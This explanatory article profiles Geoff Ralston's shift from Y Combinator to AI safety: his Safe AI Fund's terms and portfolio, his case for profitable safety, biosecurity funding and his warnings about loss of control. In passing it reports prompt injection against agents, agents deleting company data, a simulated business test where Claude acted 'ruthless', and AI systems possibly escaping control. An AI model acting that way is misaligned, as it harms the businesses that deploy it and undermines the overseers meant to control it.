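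Garry Tan went through Y Combinator as a founder in 2008, became a partner at about the same time as Ralston, and wrote some of its internal software before leaving in 2015 to focus on his venture firm, Initialized Capital. Seibel was the obvious internal candidate. People of Color in Tech (2025) mentions reports that he was disappointed not to get the job, though he told Wired that he would have accepted it but did not feel slighted.

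In December 2022 Ralston put the combined value of Y Combinator's companies at more than $600 billion, up from more than $200 billion two years earlier. These totals are a poor measure of his own decisions, because companies such as Stripe and Airbnb, which account for much of the value, went through the programme long before he was president. Y Combinator funded roughly 1,400 companies in 2021 and 2022, after funding just over 2,500 in its first fifteen years. The 1,400 are a better test of his decisions, but most were too young to judge when he left.

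Tan took over in January 2023. He had said he would consider expanding the programme if its quality stayed the same, according to Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator's Next Chief, Garry Tan, Is Open to Expansion* (2022). Two months after he arrived, Y Combinator shut down the Continuity fund, one of the units Ralston had overseen. Tan later increased the number of batches from two a year to four.

Ralston told Terra in 2026 that many organisations get succession wrong. He advised thinking carefully about the criteria, getting as much agreement on them as possible and accepting that luck plays a part. He thought the four batches were working and called Y Combinator's size, which he estimated at about 500 companies a year, "a pretty good level". He still saw no reason why it could not fund 1,000 or more a year. In 2021 he had proposed 2,000 a year, in two batches of 1,000.

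## Why did he turn to AI safety, and what has he funded?

Ralston left Y Combinator at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. People wanted him to talk about startups, and he travelled the world to do so. "But I would always just talk about AI," he said in TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026), a short profile for the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Ralston has not named any one event that turned him to AI safety. In June 2026, the host of Terra's podcast suggested that he had watched AI develop up close while working with Sam Altman, who left Y Combinator to run OpenAI. Ralston didn't mention Altman in his answer. He said AI was perhaps the most transformative technology people have ever made, because adding intelligence is useful in almost every human activity, and that it could do great harm for the same reason. He said he wanted his own children, and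 everyone else's, to flourish in the world it produces.

A year earlier he had made a more specific argument on another podcast, in Metacast's *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025). According to the episode description, he thinks of AI systems as entities that will change how people work, live and relate to each other, rather than as just tools. The distinction matters for safety because a tool mostly does harm when it breaks or someone misuses it, while a system that acts on its own could also do harm by working well towards the wrong goal.

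### The fund and its terms

Ralston announced the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) in April 2025. TIME reports that he launched it with his own money. According to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, he would not disclose its size, its backers or the number of planned investments, so other people may have contributed too. *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, in the investor directory Superscout, gives 2024 as the founding year but lists no investment from that year. TIME's date of 2025 is more reliable. SAIF also stands for the Safe AI Forum, a separate nonprofit that *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* says began under the research organisation FAR.AI.

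The fund's name, SAIF, is a pun on SAFE, the contract it uses to invest. It invests $100,000 in each company on a SAFE with a $10 million valuation cap. According to Superscout, the cap is "post-money", the standard form, so SAIF's share is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or 1 percent. Other early investors' SAFEs reduce the founders' share but not SAIF's, because the cap already counts them. Investors in the next round do reduce SAIF's share. If they buy 20 percent of the company, it falls to 0.8 percent.

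This assumes that investors in the next round value the company at more than $10 million. If they value it at only $5 million before their investment, the cap has no effect and SAIF's $100,000 converts into about 2 percent of the company.

These terms are generous to founders. Y Combinator pays $125,000 for its first 7 percent, which values a company at just under $1.8 million, so SAIF pays more than five times as much for each percentage point. But Y Combinator also provides a three-month programme, a much larger second investment and a name that other investors recognise. McKay saw SAIF as a step towards an accelerator or a first large funding round, and Ralston coaches its founders on their Y Combinator applications. He also holds weekly office hours with each company and introduces founders to investors and possible corporate partners, according to a funding notice, *Safe Artificial Intelligence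 Fund*.

In his launch statement, *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston said he wanted to fund products that improve information security, help people spot disinformation, or make advanced AI models easier to align and interpret. Aligning a model means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpreting it means working out what happens inside it. He also wanted early warning of new pathogens, "superhuman forecasting tools" and software for negotiating trade deals and treaties. Some of these ideas would make AI itself safer, while others would use AI to help society cope with dangers of any origin. The only exclusion Superscout mentions is fully autonomous weapons.

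Ralston argued on the 2025 podcast that even with a good cause, safety startups need product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want to buy.

### Which companies has SAIF backed?

By August 2026, SAIF had invested in nearly 30 companies. At $100,000 each, that is a little under $3 million, though the fund may have put more into some of them. One big success could pay for all the rest. If a company reached a value of $1 billion and later funding rounds had cut SAIF's stake to 0.5%, that stake would be worth $5 million.

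Ralston has named three of the companies. Lucid Computing gives customers cryptographic assurance of where an AI model is running, so they do not have to take the operator's word for it. This is useful to companies that must keep their data in a particular country, and it could help governments enforce export controls on advanced AI chips. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, regulators have no reliable way to track where those chips end up.

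Lucid may have to compete with Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built its own location check and demonstrated it privately. Nvidia planned to offer it as an optional software update, which a smuggler would have good reason not to install. Governments might also prefer proof from a company that does not sell the chips. But most of the demand for such proof in export control would come from government rules, so Lucid's prospects in that market depend on politics as well as its technology.

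The AI Underwriting Company, or AIUC, sells insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, Fortune (2025) reported. AIUC wrote a standard called AIUC-1, with more than 50 requirements, and outside auditors check companies against it. The standard covers risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. In February 2026 AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, discussed its first policy, for the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

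Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend small businesses against attacks as they happen. Attackers can use AI to find more victims at less cost, and small firms rarely have their own security staff.

Another Superscout page adds Goodfire, which does interpretability research, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, and SureMark, which protects people against deepfakes. It also lists four companies that test, secure or govern AI agents: AgentHub, Archia, Astha AI and Mission Control AI. The directory is a weak source, since its claim that SAIF typically leads funding rounds is hard to believe of a fund that invests $100,000 at a time. If its list is right, though, much of SAIF's early money went into helping businesses use agents without accidents. Ralston told Terra that this work is important to the companies concerned but "rather mundane", because an agent that deletes a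 company's data does not threaten humanity.

### Can safety be profitable?

Ralston explained the thinking behind the fund in *How profits can drive AI safety* (November 2025). He complained that "safety" had become a dirty word in parts of Silicon Valley, where people dismissed anyone who cared about it as an enemy of progress. His answer was to make safety profitable. He wrote that investors who back safety startups seek returns like any other investors, and that wider adoption of AI follows as a side effect.

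He compared AI with aviation and cybersecurity, two fields where safety created the trust that allowed growth. Decades of work had made flying, an inherently risky activity, feel routine, and about five billion passengers flew the previous year. Cybersecurity, by his figure a $300 billion industry, lets people trust the internet enough to do business on it.

The aviation comparison leaves out the regulators. Governments certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes, and an airline cannot opt out to save money. Cybersecurity is a closer parallel, as Ralston himself says, because many companies buy it voluntarily, though mainly to protect themselves. A company will pay to stop an AI agent from wiping its own database, but it has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers unless the law makes it liable for the harm.

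Among SAIF's investments, insurance is the best answer to this objection. If companies are liable for what their AI agents do, they need cover, and an insurer can charge careful customers less. The market is growing. *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), from the trade site AgentInsured, counted at least twelve insurers or programmes writing substantial AI cover in April 2026. Meanwhile, the largest general insurers were filing exclusions to remove AI risks from their ordinary policies. That should send more customers to specialists such as AIUC, but it may also mean the big insurers do not think they can price the risk.

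Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. AgentInsured lists limits of $9.25 million and $25 million for a single risk, while Ralston puts the cost of COVID-19 at up to $14 trillion. A company that caused a disaster on that scale would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of the damage. Its premium and its incentive to be careful therefore cannot reflect the harm it might do.

Customers also need to know whether a safety product works. Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate's weight will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it. AIUC took Moody's, the credit rating agency, as one of its models. That precedent is awkward because, before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling them had paid for the ratings. An insurer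 has a better reason to be strict, since it loses money when it certifies a bad risk. But traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so the strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC carries itself.

Competition probably discourages faults that customers notice, but customers cannot easily tell how a model would behave in situations they never see. The AI safety researcher known as Davidad is more optimistic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he argues that competition now favours alignment because misaligned products do not sell. However, the same episode discusses tests by Andon Labs in which Anthropic's Claude was "ruthless" when it ran a simulated business.

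Ralston insists that safety companies must become profitable because safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". Investors seem interested. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counted $369 million of investment in AI safety companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in 2026 up to May. These figures come from a firm that sells market research, and they don't show whether the companies are profitable. Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab* describes another AI safety accelerator besides SAIF, founded in San Francisco in early 2025, whose startups have raised more than $10 million and sell to major AI companies.

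But philanthropy may be less scarce than Ralston assumed. The grantmaker EA Funds expects a lot of charitable money to arrive soon and worries that the field has too few organisations to use it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. If EA Funds is right, Ralston's experience helping people start organisations could be more useful than his $100,000, whether or not those organisations make a profit.

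People who think AI is advancing too fast object instead to the faster adoption that Ralston presents as a benefit of safety companies. In his launch statement, he says that whether to accelerate is "no longer the question", but for these critics it is still the main one. A product that makes businesses comfortable with AI agents also brings more revenue to the companies developing stronger ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the product also reduces the worst risks, and a tool that stops agents from deleting files probably does little about those.

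Ralston concedes much of this near the end of the essay, where he writes that some of the gravest dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". His examples are existential threats from misaligned systems, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. He says these dangers need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. This limits his claim considerably, because it leaves markets only the risks that businesses already have some reason to fix.

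### From AI agents to pandemics

Less than a year later, Ralston had shifted SAIF's focus more toward catastrophic risks. He told TIME that his team had become "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference. TIME does not report why. The fund was little more than a year old, too young for most of its companies to have succeeded or failed, so the doubt was probably about the kind of risk the companies addressed rather than their finances.

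His main concern became biosecurity. He had worked with at least one biotechnology company before. The MATS programme's *Geoff Ralston* lists Ginkgo, which engineers microbes, among the Y Combinator companies he advised. SAIF had asked for early warning of pathogens from the start, and by November 2025 it had invested in work on biological threats. In 2026 Ralston launched a nonprofit to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion in philanthropic investment to defend against pathogens and pandemics.

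Ralston told Terra that COVID-19 was a "mild" pandemic because an infected person's chance of dying was fairly low, yet it still killed between 7 and 30 million people. AI could soon help someone create a pathogen that causes a much worse pandemic. He wants a "worldwide immune system" to protect people against both natural and engineered outbreaks, and he thinks experts already know what it should consist of.

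He gave Terra three examples of what startups are building. One company he knows well is working on "bio radar", which would detect a dangerous pathogen early enough to isolate it before it spreads. Others make filters for DNA synthesis, which would make it harder to order the sequences for a dangerous pathogen from the commercial suppliers that sell custom DNA to laboratories. A third group is developing treatments. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, divide defence into delaying, detecting, withstanding and combating an attack. These startups would mostly help to delay, detect and combat one.

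Scharfman and Strahle share his view of the threat. They report that synthesising a pathogen can now cost less than $100,000 and that AI models outperform experts in tests of troubleshooting laboratory work. Defence is slower to improve because much of it is physical equipment. There is also some evidence that people are trying to misuse the models. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Asking for help is far short of building a working weapon, and terrorists have simpler ways to kill people. However, Ralston's case does not depend entirely on engineered pathogens, because early detection and better treatments would also help against natural ones.

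The sum is very large for this field. Coefficient Giving, one of the main private funders of work on catastrophic biological risks, has made more than 140 grants totaling just over $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki. The Bio Action Plan asks for almost ten times as much. Governments also tend to give smaller amounts. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom together pledged $240 million to the vaccine coalition CEPI for its next five-year plan (CEPI, 2026).

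If a pandemic costs $14 trillion, Ralston's upper figure, the $2.5 billion plan would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 5,600 chance of preventing one. Almost any credible plan would look worthwhile by this calculation, so the harder task is to show that these particular projects would reduce the risk.

The plan also marks a change from Ralston's essay. He had left pandemics off his list of dangers that markets could not solve, and had treated biological threats as a field for startups. Now he was asking donors for $2.5 billion while still investing in the startups. The combination makes sense, because a business can sell a filter to a DNA supplier but cannot easily charge everyone who benefits from early detection, which also protects countries and companies that have not paid for it.

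In October 2026 the British government announced a biosecurity laboratory that will use AI to develop medical countermeasures against new pathogens. The government will invest £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million between them, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026). At the exchange rate CEPI used a month earlier, the total is about $400 million, a sixth of what the Bio Action Plan seeks.

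### Loss of control and the frontier labs

Ralston takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, but he told Terra that he tended to focus on more practical concerns. He said that "the control problem's a real one" and that people disagree widely about how likely and how bad such a loss would be. For agents inside companies, he endorsed what he and the host called a bureaucracy, meaning rules and checks that the agents have to work within. He did not suggest that this would contain a system far more intelligent than people.

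He sounded more worried in TIME two months later. According to the profile, he believes that today's AI systems have minds people only partly understand, and that future ones may escape human control. He also said that, for the most part, every frontier lab (a company that develops the most advanced models) was being "incredibly irresponsible", in some cases "with the absolute best intentions". His criticism covers OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, who chose him as president of Y Combinator. TIME quotes no example of the conduct he meant, so it is hard to tell whether he objects to particular decisions or to the race itself to build stronger systems.

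Ralston compares the coming years to walking a tightrope over a precipice, and says people must use whatever leverage they have to get across. His own leverage includes money, a network of founders and a well-known name, but he has been slow to use the name. He told TIME that he had been much more willing to give up money than the comfort of staying out of public life, and added, "Maybe that's a failing." Much of his work is therefore private, in weekly meetings with SAIF's founders and at MATS, where he mentors people who want to start AI safety organisations.
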